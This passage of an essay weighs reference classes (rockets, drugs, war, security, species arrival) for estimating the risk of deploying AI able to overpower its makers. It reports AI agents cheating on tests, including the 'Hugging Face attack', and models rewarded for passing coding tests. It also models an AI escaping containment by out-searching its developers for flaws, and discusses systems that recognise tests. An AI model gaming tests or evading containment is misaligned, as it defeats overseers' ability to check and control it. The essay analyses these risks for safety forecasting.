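A reader of Barak's review objected that current methods make failures less frequent without ruling out very large ones. If so, developers could recover from many small failures and then face a fatal one, with no medium-sized failures in between. Barak agreed that things would end badly if alignment methods did not improve fast enough, but still expected many bad outcomes before an extinction, which would give people chances to learn. Barak also thinks that today's methods will not work on much more capable systems and that humanity could waste every chance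 it gets, so the disagreement with Yudkowsky is narrower than it first appears.

### Evidence of high or low transfer

Transfer is the extent to which lessons from tests and weaker systems hold for the first real use. It would appear high if safety methods that worked on one generation of AI also worked unchanged on the next, if researchers could predict a new model's faults before testing it, and if AI systems behaved the same whether or not they believed they were in a test.

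One reader of Barak's review asked developers to show that their methods work on easier problems first, such as getting current models to almost never lie in their reasoning or delete whole codebases. Another reader warned against trying to reduce the rate of such failures to zero, since a falling rate can feel like progress when it isn't. A low rate is better evidence if the developer has not trained the model against the same test.

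Transfer would look low if each generation had new kinds of faults, or if old faults returned after developers thought they had fixed them. Barak says the evidence would favour Yudkowsky and Soares more if AI systems crossed some threshold and began to behave completely strategically. Kokotajlo would be more optimistic about learning in time if AI systems repeatedly took over a company's data centre and were caught before any takeover became permanent, but did not expect this to happen. The Hugging Face attack was a partial example, although the agents seem to have been trying to pass a test rather than escape human control.

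The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed. In 2025 Barak was encouraged by Anthropic's claim that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was both its most capable and its most aligned model yet. He also noted that developers could often trace an AI's bad behaviour to its training, such as rewards for passing coding tests. So developers knew well before the Hugging Face attack that AI systems might cheat on tests. Weaker systems had shown this kind of fault, but developers had not removed it, and the harm was greater than before.

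GPT-6.1 Astra fits the same pattern, since extra alignment training did not fix its faults but tests found them before release. So far, developers seem better at recognising familiar faults in new models than at fixing them. In the invented example, a large risk remained because repairs were unreliable, even when weaker systems revealed 99% of the faults. But these cases show only how well lessons from one system apply to another while people can still correct both.

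## Which past cases resemble deploying advanced AI

No past case combines all the features that would make a very powerful AI dangerous. A failed spacecraft is usually beyond repair, but it can't work against the people who built it. Earlier AI systems have acted against their developers' wishes, but people could still switch them off. Each comparison is therefore misleading, often in a predictable direction. Most of them also count against premise 3, that the failure would be fatal. Where usable counts exist, fewer than one failure in ten harmed anyone outside the project.

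### Six kinds of engineering

Steven Byrnes, who worked at an engineering research firm before turning to AI safety, describes what engineers do when a system must work the first time in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* (2026). They know exactly what the system should do and in what conditions. They have models that predict its behaviour from its parts, and they check those models against tests that produce many measurements instead of just a pass or fail. Byrnes's colleagues built a component for the Parker Solar Probe this way, and it worked in the Sun's outer atmosphere, where they could not have tested it beforehand.

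The next table rates six kinds of engineering on similar features. The ratings are rough judgements.

| Class | How well people understand it | How closely tests match use | Correction after first use | Can it act against its makers? | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rockets and spacecraft | Well | Partly | Rare for that craft, usual for the next one | No | Level 3 |
| Software releases | Well, apart from interactions | Closely in ordinary use | Usually quick | No | Level 1 |
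| Chips | Very well | Closely | Slow and costly | No | Level 1 or 2 |
| Drugs | Poorly | Poorly in animals, better in people | Doctors can stop the drug but not always undo the harm | No | Level 2 |
| Infrastructure | Well for familiar designs | Partly, since the full load may come years later | Usual, unless it collapses | No | Level 2 |
| Earlier AI releases | Poorly | Partly | Usually quick once someone notices | To a limited extent | Level 1 |
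| An AI able to overpower its makers | Poorly, so far | Unknown | None if it resists | Yes | Unknown |

Spacecraft are the closest match in one respect, which is that mistakes are hard to correct after launch. Engineers understand the physics of a rocket far better than anyone understands the inner workings of an AI model, which makes the rocket failure rate too low as a guide. But companies such as SpaceX accept crashes that they could have paid to avoid, which makes it too high. It is hard to say which error is larger. A former aerospace engineer who commented on *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* recalls that about half of early cubesats, small satellites built from off-the-shelf parts, never made contact or died within days. The rate later fell to about 20%, mostly through repetition that a first attempt lacks: companies launched many copies of one design,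 and builders could buy parts that had already flown.

Ordinary software and AI models are both programs, but programmers write ordinary software line by line, while training produces a model's behaviour without anyone specifying it in detail. Software defect counts overstate the danger of a typical fault, since most faults never matter much, but understate the harm a fault could do in a system that nobody can patch.

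Despite thorough simulations, 95% of new chips need a second version, so AI developers should expect surprises too. But using that rate as the chance of disaster would greatly overestimate the risk, because most chip revisions harm nobody.

A chemist can make a molecule precisely without knowing what it will do in a human body, and an AI developer can likewise run a training process exactly as planned without knowing what goals it will produce. The 93% failure rate for drugs is too high as an estimate of danger, because it includes drugs that just didn't work, and an AI that doesn't work is not a threat. The share of approved drugs that companies withdrew for safety, 1.4%, is probably too low, because those drugs had already passed years of trials.

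A dam above a town exposes the public to danger all at once, and its holding at low water is weak evidence that it will hold when the reservoir is full. Tests of weak AI systems may likewise be poor evidence about stronger ones. But designers of ordinary dams and bridges work from codes based on more than a century of collapses, so the collapse rate of these structures is almost certainly too low an estimate of the failure rate for a new kind of AI.

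Earlier AI releases have the most in common with deploying advanced AI, including the developers, the training methods and some of the faults. Their record is too reassuring, though, because none of those systems could have overpowered humanity.

All six records may also be too reassuring because, as Yudkowsky argues in his post, competent engineers turn down projects they don't understand well enough. An aerospace engineer asked to build a contagious virus that stops ageing would refuse, because nobody knows what a working one would look like. The records therefore consist mostly of projects that experts thought feasible. If companies build superintelligence before they understand it, they will be attempting something those engineers would have refused. This is a good point, but how much it matters depends on how well developers understand AI by then.

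### Specifications and tests

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI has argued that alignment researchers should copy other engineers and write detailed specifications, perhaps hundreds of pages long. Byrnes's post, partly a reply to Achiam, imagines an AI that founds and runs a company as Jeff Bezos did with Amazon. Nobody could have given Bezos a specification in 1994 for the cloud computing business that Amazon later ran, because no such business existed. An AI like this would be valuable because it did things nobody had thought of.

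Byrnes also doubts that a long list of prohibitions would help, because a capable AI that obeyed only the letter of the rules would find loopholes, and one that obeyed their spirit would need only the rule "Don't do bad things". The second claim goes too far, because a well-meaning system might still need to learn what its developers consider bad. A commenter notes that AI companies already write long specifications for their chatbots as a large part of their safety work. Such documents are most useful for situations that people can foresee.

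Tests are less useful if a system can recognise them. In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, Daniel Kokotajlo imagines a space capsule whose software contains a variable set to 1 in every test and to 0 only when astronauts are aboard. Other parts of the program depend on this variable, and the engineers can't read the code.

Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that about 11 million of its diesel cars had software that could recognise emissions tests and reduce pollution during them. The cars had passed official tests for years, which badly misled anyone who relied on the results. Researchers exposed the problem by measuring exhaust on the road. People wrote that software deliberately, so the case doesn't show how often an AI would learn to behave this way.

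### War and the Maginot Line

In war, an opponent looks for the weakest point in a plan and attacks it. Yudkowsky's example is the Maginot Line, the chain of forts that France built along its eastern border in the 1930s. The forts had underground railways and air conditioning, and Yudkowsky thinks they would easily have held in the First World War. French commanders left a gap at the Ardennes, a hilly forest, because they expected an army to need at least three days to cross it, and probably a week, which would have given them time to bring up troops. In May 1940 German forces crossed faster than expected, protected by aircraft, and France fell within weeks. Some French war games had hinted at the danger, but the high command dismissed them.

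Historians describe the purpose of the Maginot Line differently. Bret Devereaux explains in *Collections* (2021) that a country can build fortresses to block some lines of attack and steer an invader towards others, as France did before both world wars. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Fall of France*, the French expected the Germans to come through Belgium and planned to meet them there. By this standard the Line worked, because the main German attack went around it.

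France lost the battle that followed. Intersec (2024) calls the original French strategy sound but says a late change undid it. The change sent a reserve army towards the Netherlands, so the army was too far north to help when the Germans broke through. *Trying Not to Lose It*, a 2023 journal article, notes that military studies commonly blame French doctrine and how the Allies used their tanks.

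The Maginot Line's forts did their job, but France's defence still failed because it also relied on a field army and on a guess that the Germans could not cross the Ardennes quickly. France had no second try. An AI developer could similarly have a monitor that catches every attack it was designed to catch, and still lose control of its AI through a system the monitor does not cover.

Byrnes raises a more serious objection in the comments, which is that Germany also had only one try, and won. If every war has one winner and one loser, half of all sides succeed. An army only has to make fewer mistakes than its opponent, whereas a rocket has to survive heat, vibration and vacuum however badly anyone else performs.

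Playing only once even helps the weaker side. A player who wins 60% of games against an opponent will win a best-of-five match about 68% of the time. But a single game helps the weaker side little if the gap in ability is very large. As another commenter points out, an adult who gets only one game of chess against a baby should still win easily.

The 50% failure rate in war would be too low for people facing an AI far more capable than they are, and too high if they caught a hostile AI while it was still weak. War is also a poor guide to how bad a failure with AI would be, because defeated countries usually survive. The Allies liberated France in 1944, but humanity has no outside allies to help it recover from defeat by an AI.

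### Computer security

Attackers in computer security also search for flaws, and they can easily do so many times. *How Does the Offense Defense Balance Scale* (2019) uses simple models of ground invasions and cyberattacks. In both, as the two sides invest more, the attacker benefits at first and the defender later.

A small example illustrates this. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and the attacker and the defender each find any given flaw with probability *x*, independently. The defender fixes every flaw it finds, and the attacker succeeds with any that remain. The chance of at least one successful attack is

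1 − (1 − *x*(1 − *x*))¹⁰

If a system has ten flaws, and an attacker and a defender each have an independent 10% chance of finding each one, there is a 61% chance that the attacker finds at least one flaw the defender missed. That figure rises to 94% when each side has a 50% chance of finding each flaw, then falls back to 61% at 90% and to about 10% at 99%. Greater effort on both sides eventually favours the defender, who finds almost every flaw.

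This is encouraging if developers can use AI to search for flaws in their own safeguards. But the example assumes that both sides are equally good at searching. If an AI found 99% of the flaws in its containment and its developers found 90%, it would have a 65% chance of escaping.

If an AI has no hostile aims, Quintin Pope's objection to comparing AI with computer security is reasonable, and the security record is too pessimistic. But that record would understate the risk from a hostile AI more capable than any human hacker.

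### New technologies in general

Hardly any new technology has caused a catastrophe when people first used it. Early trains and aircraft killed people, but never enough to threaten a whole society. AI is clearly a new technology, and people have often feared inventions that turned out well. But most inventions, such as the zip, could never have caused a catastrophe, so including them in the comparison makes the danger look tiny.

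Some harms also take a long time to appear. Manufacturers began using chemicals called CFCs in refrigerators in the 1930s. Scientists warned in 1974 that CFCs could damage the ozone layer, and governments agreed in 1987 to limit them. People had time to correct the mistake because the damage built up slowly. An invention can also be far worse for people who had no part in it. European ships carried smallpox and other diseases to the Americas, where epidemics killed a large share of the population.

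Survivorship bias explains some of the good record. Lists of inventions mostly contain things that people kept using, so they leave out many that proved too dangerous. Like the record of AI releases, they could not include a case of human extinction. Suppose people had developed nine kinds of technology, each with a 20% chance of causing human extinction. Humanity would survive all nine only 13% of the time (0.8⁹), but any survivors would count nine successes out of nine. Philosophers disagree about whether survivors should take their own existence as evidence that the risk was low.

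Disasters that leave survivors are better evidence. Suppose each of the nine technologies had a 20% chance of causing extinction and a 20% chance of killing a third of humanity without causing extinction. If humanity survived, the chance that a given technology had killed a third of humanity would be 0.2/0.8, or 25%. The chance that none of the nine had done so would be about 8% (0.75⁹). No technology has killed a third of humanity, so survivorship probably can't explain the whole record.

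This reasoning doesn't apply to a technology that would either work or kill everyone, which is roughly how Yudkowsky and Soares see superintelligence. Such an AI is probably less likely to work on the first attempt than the general record suggests, because hardly any earlier invention could make its own plans.

### More capable species and other classes

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Freitas-Groff tried to estimate the risk from superhuman AI using reference classes, which are kinds of events that its arrival might resemble. Freitas-Groff found several measures for each class and averaged them, giving more weight to the most relevant. The table shows the weighted averages for a 50-year period, with Freitas-Groff's views on how each might mislead.

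| Reference class | What the figure measures | Average | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| More capable species | Share of other species driven to extinction | 6.7% | Unclear, perhaps too low |
| Threatening inventions | Chance of human extinction, given none so far | 3.9% | Too high |
| Defective products | Share with a serious defect | 2.3% | Too high for recalls, too low for deaths |
| AI systems to date | Chance of eight billion deaths | 0.07% | Too low |
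| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids | Chance of human extinction | 0.005% | Too low |

Freitas-Groff gives the most weight to the arrival of more capable species. Arguments that an AI would seize resources are mostly about intelligence in general, so they should also apply to animals. About half of all species of megafauna, the largest animals, died out soon after humans arrived. The other great apes are not known to have caused any extinctions, so averaging that loss over the eight living species of great ape gives about 6% per species. Averaging it over 450 species of primate gives about 0.1%.

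The last figure seems far too low, because it treats the arrival of a new lemur species as comparable to the arrival of a superintelligence. But using humans alone means choosing the one species known to have done the damage. The comparison also has a large gap, since people design AI but mammoths did not design humans. If people can design AI well, the figures for species are too high.

It is also uncertain how fast an AI would act. Humans took thousands of years to wipe out the megafauna, but an AI might act much faster. Freitas-Groff gives half the weight to the assumption that an AI would move at the pace of a biological species, which makes the risk from human-like extinctions zero over 50 years. The other half goes to a timescale based on how much computation the AI performs, which allows the full effect within that period. This even split is a judgement that can't be checked against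 the historical record.

For threatening inventions, Freitas-Groff uses the small-sample formula from the introduction, which becomes 0.5/(*n* + 1) when there have been no extinctions. The published estimates are 5%, which implies counting nine broad categories of invention, and 0.6%, which implies counting about 81 separate inventions. Both estimates cover the same history and differ only in how finely it is divided.

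The defect figures vary even more. Manufacturers recall about 58% of car models within 50 years, but Freitas-Groff's best guess is that a defective component kills about three in every billion of its owners. The estimate for AI systems to date is close to worthless, as Freitas-Groff largely admits, because none of the curves fitted to the few recorded deaths passed a statistical test.

Across the classes, the estimated chance of human extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, with averages from 0.03% to about 4%. The study also estimates that AI would control between 5% and 60% of the resources now available to people, with averages of 16% to 26%. This second estimate draws on such things as government spending and how much work machines could automate. It is not a chance of disaster, because an AI could manage a large part of the economy for people's benefit.

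Freitas-Groff calls the work rough and concludes that past cases justify concern about AI but mostly don't make doom more likely than not. That conclusion seems fair, but the lowest estimates deserve little weight because they rely heavily on threats that cannot choose their targets, such as asteroids.

### How often failures harmed the public

Premise 3 holds only if most failures are of the fatal kind. The next table tests this with the records that allow a count. For rockets, it combines the failed debuts on Seradata's list with those since 2023. For AI releases, it includes the doubtful cases.

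| Failures counted | Number | Reached level 4 | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First flights of new rockets, 1990 to 2013 and 2023 to 2026 | 23 | 1 | 4% | Under 1% to 19% |
| First attempts to land on the Moon | 7 | 0 | 0% | Below 0.01% to 29% |
| Approved drugs with a later safety problem | 71 | 3 withdrawn | 4% | 1% to 11% |
| Major AI releases in 2025 that needed correction | 5 | 0 | 0% | Below 0.01% to 38% |

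For drugs, withdrawal is only a stand-in for level 4, and the true share is probably higher because some drugs that stayed on sale also injured people. The count of AI releases excludes the attack on Hugging Face because it happened in an internal test. Adding it would make the share 1 in 6, but that would mean including a case because it was severe.

The other classes have no comparable counts. The share for chips must be close to zero. The Therac-25 shows that software can kill, but nobody has counted the faulty programs that killed no one. For infrastructure, structural failures are only about 1% of serious shortfalls, if the records of dam failures and dam budgets cover similar dams. However, a single structural failure can kill hundreds of people.

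Even the widest interval in the table reaches only 38%, well below a majority of failures. Level 4 also has a much lower threshold than premise 3, because it includes failures that cause a single serious injury. No failure in these records came close to killing everyone. The engineering record therefore gives premise 3 no direct support.

It doesn't refute premise 3 either, because precautions such as remote launch sites and small first doses kept many of these shares low. When precautions were missing or failed, as in the villages downwind of Castle Bravo, many more people suffered. An AI with access to computers all over the world might leave nobody at a safe distance. Whether precautions would work against it depends mainly on its goals and abilities. The closest historical comparison is the arrival of humans among the megafauna, which is only one case.

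## How to weigh competing reference classes

Freitas-Groff's estimates of the chance of human extinction ran from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on the reference class. No formula can pick the right class. Launch regulators have a similar problem when they must estimate the chance that a rocket that has never flown will fail. Their methods still rely on judgement, but require people to write it down so that others can see how much the estimate depends on it.

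### One case, many classes

The logician John Venn described the problem of competing reference classes in *The Logic of Chance* (1866). Everything has countless properties and so belongs to countless classes. Venn imagined that living in Madeira harms nine in ten English people but helps nine in ten people with tuberculosis. An English person with tuberculosis belongs to both groups. Both figures can be true, but we can infer almost nothing from them about English people with tuberculosis. If such people make up a small part of both groups, Madeira could help nearly all of them or nearly none.

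The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed in *The Theory of Probability* (1949) that forecasters use the narrowest class with reliable statistics. For Venn's patient, that would be English people with tuberculosis who had moved to Madeira, provided there were enough of them.

Reichenbach's rule is sensible, but it often doesn't settle which class to use. Narrowing a class makes its members more relevant but leaves fewer of them, and the rule doesn't specify how many are enough. Two classes can also overlap without either being narrower. For example, a new company's launch of a rocket with a proven engine belongs with launches by new companies and with launches using proven engines, and there may be no data on launches that are both. For AI, the narrowest class is systems able to overpower their makers, which has no past members.

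The reference class problem is obvious when probability is defined as a frequency in a class, but Alan Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that the other main definitions also have it. Someone who treats probabilities as degrees of belief, for example, still needs a reason to believe one number over another. Hájek's answer is that probabilities are always relative to some condition. The patient has one chance of improving given English nationality and another given tuberculosis, and both are correct. This removes the apparent contradiction, but the patient still has to choose which probability to use when deciding whether to go to Madeira.

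### Reference class forecasting

In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman joined a team writing a school course on decision-making. The members expected to finish in about two years. Kahneman then asked one of them, an expert on curricula, how similar teams had done. About 40% had never finished, and the others had taken seven to ten years. The expert had known this but had still given an estimate close to everyone else's. The team finished eight years later.

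Kahneman and Amos Tversky turned the lesson into a procedure in 1979. A forecaster chooses a reference class, finds the average outcome, makes a personal estimate, and then moves that estimate towards the average:

forecast = *m* + *r*(*e* − *m*)

Here *m* is the class average, *e* is the personal estimate, and *r* is the correlation between past estimates and outcomes. The formula assumes that estimates and outcomes vary by similar amounts. The couple planning a kitchen expected it to take four weeks, but their neighbours' kitchens took eight. If *r* is 0.3, the couple should forecast 8 + 0.3 × (4 − 8), or 6.8 weeks. The forecast would equal the neighbours' average if *r* were 0 and the couple's own estimate if it were 1.

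Dan Lovallo and Kahneman recommended the method to business executives in *Delusions of Success* (2003). A year later Flyvbjerg adapted it for British transport planners, who increase their cost estimates by a percentage based on past overruns. For railways, adding 40% gave a 50% chance of staying within budget, and adding 57% gave an 80% chance.

Flyvbjerg's method was first used on a handful of projects, including a tram line in Edinburgh with a basic estimate of £255 million. The planners had allowed £320 million. The method gave a budget of £357 million for a 50% chance of staying within it, and £400 million for an 80% chance. The city later built a somewhat different route, which opened in 2014 and cost £776 million. The method had raised the estimate, but not nearly enough. One miss doesn't discredit the forecast, since budgets with an 80% chance of holding should be exceeded one time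 in five. But a one-in-five chance of exceeding £400 million doesn't show how large the overrun could be.

Larger tests are encouraging. Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016) found that reference class forecasting predicted the cost and duration of real projects more accurately than the usual methods. Chang and colleagues (2016) found that less than an hour of training that included comparison classes made forecasters 6% to 11% more accurate in a long forecasting tournament on world politics. Those who reported using comparison classes also tended to do better, though they may have been better forecasters anyway.

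Both tests support the method when close precedents exist, but they don't show that it works for something as new as an AI able to overpower its makers.

### When each side picks its own class

Yudkowsky accepts the outside view for problems like student deadlines. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) found that students expected to finish their theses in 34 days on average and took about 55. The next thesis will probably run late for the same reasons. In blog posts in 2009 and 2010, Yudkowsky argued that the outside view becomes unreliable when the new case has different causes from every case in the reference class.

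People can choose a reference class to suit their conclusion. An optimist might compare AI to earlier inventions, none of which caused human extinction, while a pessimist might compare it to the arrival of humans, after which many large animals went extinct. If each insists that only their own comparison is the outside view, they can only repeat themselves. Forecasters call this *reference class tennis*. Yudkowsky's objection is a good one, and it applies equally to anyone who uses lost space probes to estimate AI's failure rate.

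In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), Kokotajlo objects instead to how loosely people use the phrase. It once meant reference class forecasting, but people now also use it for extending a trend, deferring to experts, arguing from a single analogy or correcting for a suspected bias. The evidence for the original method does not carry over to the other uses. Kokotajlo suggests that people drop the phrase and name the method they are using. "The outside view is that AI will be fine" could mean that most experts think so or that most inventions turned out well, and a critic would need different evidence against each.

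Forecasters can also make it harder to choose a convenient class by writing down what counts as similar before looking at failure rates. US launch regulators ask for something close to this.

### How US regulators treat an untried rocket

The FAA lets a company launch a rocket only if the expected number of casualties among the general public is at most 1 in 10,000. In its simplest form, the calculation is

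expected casualties = chance of failure × expected casualties if the rocket fails

The company therefore has to estimate the probability of failure even for a rocket that has never flown. Under the eCFR's *Subpart C—Safety Requirements*, the estimate for a rocket with fewer than two flights must account for all earlier flights of vehicles "developed and launched or reentered in similar circumstances". This requires a reference class but leaves room to argue about what "similar" means.

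In 2000 the FAA proposed avoiding that argument by giving every new rocket a 31% chance of failure for its first 15 flights and 10% for the next 15. Nobody could have manipulated such a rule by choosing a convenient class. But it would have treated a company's first rocket the same as a new one from an experienced manufacturer, even though the two have had very different records.

The FAA's *Probability of Failure Analysis*, a draft guide to the current rule, has companies choose their own criteria for similarity. It suggests three main kinds: features of the vehicles, including their propellants and how mature their technology is; how hard the developers tried to prevent failure; and features of the organisations, including their experience and safety culture.

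The second kind addresses a problem raised by Starship's first flight, that some failure rates reflect a choice to accept failure. According to the FAA, developers who plan to fail early and learn from it have more failures on their first flights than those who try to remove weaknesses before launch. Outsiders rarely know how carefully a rocket was tested, so the guide suggests using indirect evidence, such as the value of its cargo. A company that puts an expensive satellite on a first flight has probably tried harder to prevent failure than one that flies a dummy weight.

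Different parts of a flight can have different reference classes. A winged spacecraft returning to Earth resembles a capsule while it is under the heaviest loads, but not while it glides. Its operator could include capsules in the reference class for the first phase but not the second.

Companies can also give each past flight a weight from 0, for no similarity, to 1, for full similarity. They should lower the weight if they know little about the earlier vehicle. A simple way to use such weights is to extend the small-sample formula from the introduction:

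(*R* + 0.5) / (*N* + 1)

*R* is now the sum of the weights of the failed flights, and *N* is the sum of the weights of all the flights. A failure with a weight of 0.3 adds 0.3 to both *R* and *N*.

### Testing whether a split means anything

Someone who divides past cases in enough ways will find a group with almost any failure rate. The FAA therefore asks that a split have a logical reason, which would rule out treating every fourth flight as a separate class. It also asks that the resulting groups differ by more than chance would explain.

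The guide illustrates this with the first two flights of new vehicles by new operators, grouped by whether the operator had built a rocket before and whether the vehicle used a new engine. The intervals below use the same small-sample method as earlier.

| Group | Failures | Raw rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All new operators | 19 of 67 | 28% | 19% to 40% |
| High risk | 10 of 14 | 71% | 45% to 89% |
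| Medium risk | 4 of 27 | 15% | 5% to 31% |
| Low risk | 5 of 26 | 19% | 8% to 37% |

Only the high-risk group is distinct. The low- and medium-risk groups overlap so much that the FAA does not consider them separate classes, and medium-risk flights failed slightly less often than low-risk ones. Together, the two groups had 9 failures in 53 flights, or 17%.

Chance is unlikely to explain the high-risk group's high failure rate. A random selection of 14 of the 67 flights would include at least 10 of the 19 failures only about once in 5,000 tries. Even if an analyst had tried 100 different splits and kept the most striking one, the chance of finding one this extreme would be at most about 2%.

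These figures should not count as another dataset of rocket failures. The FAA labels the table an example and does not name the flights or their source, so outsiders cannot check the figures. The 71% is close to the 73% found for novice developers between 1980 and 2002, but both percentages may be based on many of the same flights.

In this example, the estimate depends heavily on the weights. Suppose a new company's rocket shares features with both the high-risk flights and the other 53. Giving every flight full weight produces an estimated failure probability of 19.5/68, or 29%. If the company gives the high-risk flights a weight of 0.3 and the others full weight, it gets 12.5/58.2, or 21%. Reversing those weights gives 13.2/30.9, or 43%. All three estimates use the same 67 flights, yet the highest is about twice the lowest. To meet the casualty limit, a company using the 43% estimate would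 have to keep the danger to the public from a failure to about half the level allowed for a company using 21%.

Once a rocket has flown twice, the rule requires the company to use the rocket's own record as well. The FAA prefers to start with similar vehicles and update the estimate with each flight. It also suggests a check after every failure. The company counts the flights since the previous failure, and should reconsider its method if that number is less than

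1 / (1.5 × predicted chance of failure)

For a rocket with a predicted failure rate of 8%, the threshold is a gap of about 8.3 flights between failures. Two failures five flights apart would suggest that the company had chosen the wrong class or weights, but two failures 30 flights apart would not. AI developers could run a similar check on minor faults by predicting how many a new model will have and changing their method if they find far more. They could not do this with a failure that left nobody to correct the method.

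The guide does not seem to be final. The FAA invited comments on the draft, *Advisory Circular No. 450.131-1, Probability of Failure* (2025), until 24 September 2025, and an April 2026 copy of its list of published guides, *Commercial Space Advisory Circulars (ACs)*, does not include it. The rule itself is in force but may change. The *Recommendation Report* (2026) of the Aerospace Rulemaking Committee, a group of industry and government advisers, called for reworking it "to reflect practice". Jspace News' *FAA proposes three changes to commercial launch safety rules* (2026) describes proposals from November that concern other parts of the launch rules. Ryan's *FAA Announces New Commercial Space Rules* (2026) reports that a wider overhaul should follow in 2027.

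### Adding a margin for ignorance

The FAA's older guide, from 2005, dealt with small samples by deliberately estimating high. For a rocket with fewer than two flights, the FAA recommended using the upper end of a 60% confidence interval for the failure rate, calculated from similar flights. If the true failure rate were above that limit, a sample with so few failures would occur less than 20% of the time.

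Novice developers failed in 8 of 11 attempts, a raw rate of 73%, with an upper limit of about 86%. Experienced developers failed in 5 of 18, or 28%, with an upper limit of about 40%. The gap between the raw rate and the upper limit shrinks with more attempts. With 80 failures in 110 attempts, the raw rate would still be 73%, but the limit would fall to about 77%.

This is a good way to be cautious about a small sample, because nobody has to decide separately how much caution to apply. But it does not protect against a badly chosen reference class. A thousand flights of a proven rocket would give a narrow interval and a low upper limit, and both would be wrong for a new rocket. The 2005 method was only guidance, and the FAA could adjust the result for an individual company.

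### NASA's credit for experience

Cross and Vesely's method for NASA splits the rocket into parts and finds a reference class for each one. Their hypothetical rocket had a 13.4% chance of failing on its first flight if all its parts were new. Cross and Vesely then suppose that some parts have flown successfully on other rockets, and credit those parts with five earlier flights. This cuts the chance of failure for each upper-stage engine from 2.0% to about 0.25%. The solid boosters and some steering equipment get the same credit. The first-stage engines, electronics, stage separation and nose cone get none, because their designs or software are new.

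With these changes, the risk for the whole rocket falls from 13.4% to about 9%. The new parts account for most of the remaining risk, so lowering the estimates for the old parts further would barely change the total.

In the example, the credit depends mainly on the parts' flight history, though the method also allows credit for tests and inspections. A programme that found and fixed every hidden defect before launch could earn credit for ten flights, which would lower the risk to 1.3%. But engineers cannot know that they have found every hidden defect, and a developer is likely to judge its own testing favourably. The makers of Ariane 5 and Mars Observer would presumably have given full credit to the parts that destroyed those vehicles. Credit for past flights is safe only if the part will operate in the same conditions as before.

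Cross and Vesely also provide a formula for combining this historical estimate with an engineering model of the mature rocket:

*p* = (1 − *f*)*p*₀ + *f* *p*ₑ

*p*₀ is the model's estimate, *p*ₑ is the failure rate from early flights, and *f* is the share of early risk that remains. For a part with five flights of credit, *f* might be 0.12. If an engine's chance of failing is 0.1% according to the model and 2.0% according to early flights, the combined estimate is 0.88 × 0.1% + 0.12 × 2.0%, or about 0.33%. This is a weighted average of an inside view (the model's estimate) and an outside view (the historical rate). The historical rate contributes nearly three-quarters of the result despite its small weight, because it is 20 times as high as the model's estimate.

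### An invented estimate for AI

A forecaster could combine reference classes for AI in a similar way. All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose three classes give these chances that the first deployment of an AI able to overpower its makers ends in an irreversible disaster:

- Past engineering projects suggest 1%.
- Earlier AI systems suggest 10%.
- The arrival of a more capable species suggests 60%.

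With equal weights, the average of the three probabilities is (1% + 10% + 60%) / 3, or about 24%.

The main alternative is to average the *log-odds*. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 10% probability means odds of 1 to 9. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

The three classes have log-odds of −4.60, −2.20 and 0.41. Their average is −2.13, which is a probability of about 11%. Averaging the log-odds instead of the probabilities more than halves the estimated risk from the same evidence.

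The weights matter about as much. The next table lists them in the order engineering, earlier AI, more capable species.

| Weights | Average of probabilities | Average of log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 24% | 11% |
| 50%, 30%, 20% | 16% | 5% |
| 20%, 30%, 50% | 33% | 20% |

Averaging log-odds is also more sensitive to extreme estimates than averaging probabilities. If the engineering class gave 0.01% instead of 1%, the equally weighted average of the probabilities would fall only from 23.7% to 23.3%, while the average of the log-odds would fall from 11% to 2.5%. An estimate of exactly zero would force the log-odds result to zero, regardless of the other estimates. Anyone who averages log-odds therefore needs to be able to tell 1% from 0.01%, and historical records are seldom good enough for that.

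Methods that use log-odds have a good record at combining several people's forecasts. Satopää and colleagues (2014) found that one such method beat simple averages on questions about world politics. This is partly because forecasters often know different things, so when several of them independently think an event is unlikely, together they have more evidence than any one of them.

The reference classes in this example are competing ideas about which past cases AI will resemble, and a weight of 20% means a 20% chance that the class gives the right rate. If a forecaster interprets the weights this way, the overall probability is, by the ordinary rules of probability, the weighted average of the classes' probabilities, shown in the middle column. Averaging log-odds would be more suitable for combining the final answers of several independent forecasters who had each studied the question.

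If there will be more than one deployment, the averaging must also come last, after calculating the overall chance of disaster at each rate. Suppose there are ten deployments, and that one of the three rates applies to all of them. The chance of at least one disaster is 9.6% at the lowest rate, 65% at the middle rate and almost 100% at the highest. The average of these is 58%. Starting with the 24% average and treating the deployments as independent would give 93%. That is far too high, because if the first few deployments went well, the low rate would become more likely for the rest.

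### When no class fits

All three classes might be wrong, and a forecaster can allow for this by reserving some weight. Suppose the forecaster splits 80% of the weight equally among the three classes, which average 23.7%, and reserves 20% for the possibility that none of them applies. If none applies, the risk could be anything from 0% to 100%, so the overall estimate ranges from 0.8 × 23.7% = 19% to 19% + 20% = 39%. Reporting only the 24% average would hide that uncertainty. But a forecaster who reserved 90% of the weight would get a range too wide to be useful.

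Another approach is to break the question into steps and look for evidence on each. In a 2021 report, Carlsmith divided the risk of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 into six steps, each assuming that the earlier ones had happened. The steps were that advanced AI agents become feasible, that people have strong incentives to build them, that aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned but attractive ones, that some misaligned ones seek power in harmful ways, that this disempowers humanity, and that the result is a catastrophe. Carlsmith's estimates were

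0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

and Carlsmith later raised the total to more than 10%. Some of these steps have better evidence than the whole question does. The record of AI releases bears on whether systems misbehave in harmful ways, for example, though not on whether they could disempower everyone. The steps also show people where they disagree. Two people with totals of 1% and 20% may differ on only one or two of them.

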